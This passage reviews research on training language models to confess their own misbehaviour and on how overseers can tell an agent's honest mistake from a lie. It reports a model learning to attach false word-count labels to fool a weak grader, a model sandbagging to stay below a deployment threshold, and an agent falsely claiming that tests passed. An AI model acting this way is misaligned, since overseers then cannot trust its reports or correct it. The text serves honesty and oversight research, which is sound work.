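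The model that grades a confession can also be fooled, so OpenAI deliberately trained a model against a weak grader. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, which was to write sentences with specified numbers of words. The model learned to add labels such as "(12)" to sentences of other lengths, and the grader often accepted them. In its confessions, however, the model admitted more and more often that the counts were wrong, until it did so almost every time. The labels falsely report an operational fact, so this experiment is relevant to those in earlier sections.

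Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easier way to earn the second reward. If the grader accepts false denials half the time, confessing earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts true admissions more often than that, which is likely when the model can point to its own trick. But denial could earn more when the misbehaviour is subtle, for example if the grader accepted 97% of false denials and misunderstood 10% of true admissions. Confessions to obvious cheating are therefore limited evidence that models will confess to the misbehaviour overseers are least able to spot.

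The 2026 follow-up tested an improved version of the training and found that it mattered mainly when the model had misbehaved. The model became more likely to admit that its behaviour had broken an instruction, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model learned that OpenAI wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers, which an overseer could check, but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline.

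Confessions also cover only what the request asks for. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may detect a problem the request didn't ask about, and in many of the follow-up's comparisons, monitors did worse with confessions than with the reasoning. Those tests mostly concerned the influence of hints and biases, which confessions were not designed to reveal. Barak and colleagues also leave open whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own actions than about another model's. Comparing the two would be a useful test of privileged access.

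*Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses the concern that training a model to confess might affect its ordinary work. It puts the honest reporting in a small add-on that stays off while the model does its main task.

### Telling a mistake from a lie

Suppose an agent reports that all tests passed, but its log shows that it never ran them. It may have confused this run's plan with its results, carelessly made the claim without checking, or lied, meaning that it had information contradicting its report. What an overseer should do depends on the cause. Showing a confused agent the log again may solve the problem, while a deceptive agent would need independent checks.

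An overseer should first establish whether the agent could have known the truth. If the harness had removed the test results from the agent's context, a false report is much more likely to be a mistake. If the results were still there, the overseer can ask again in a way that changes the agent's incentives. An agent that immediately admits the omission in a confession had access to the information, although it may have looked at the log only when asked.

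The agent's reasoning can provide further evidence. In an example from Barak and colleagues, the model's reasoning included a note that its word counts might not be exact, but its output then labelled the sentences as if they were. The model may not have had the true counts, but its reasoning showed that the ones it gave were unverified.

An overseer can also vary the form of the question to help distinguish ignorance from reluctance. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, the answers correlated with what the models did at 0.22, compared with 0.04 for direct questions. A model can answer a comparison without stating an embarrassing figure about itself, so some of the error on direct questions may have been denial, although comparisons may simply be easier to answer.

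A model's activations could give an overseer more direct evidence. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on activations to detect whether a model internally treats a statement as true. The classifiers' readings remained stable when researchers told the models to answer deceptively, and the classifiers could detect lies when models denied knowledge they very likely had. Such a classifier might show whether an agent treats "I ran the tests" as true while reporting it.

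Researchers would first have to validate the classifier on agents' reports about their own work. They could instruct some agents to lie about a log and give others an altered log that makes an honest mistake likely, then see whether the classifier separates the two groups. It would also need to work on agents that lie without being told to, since following an order to deceive may look different inside the model.
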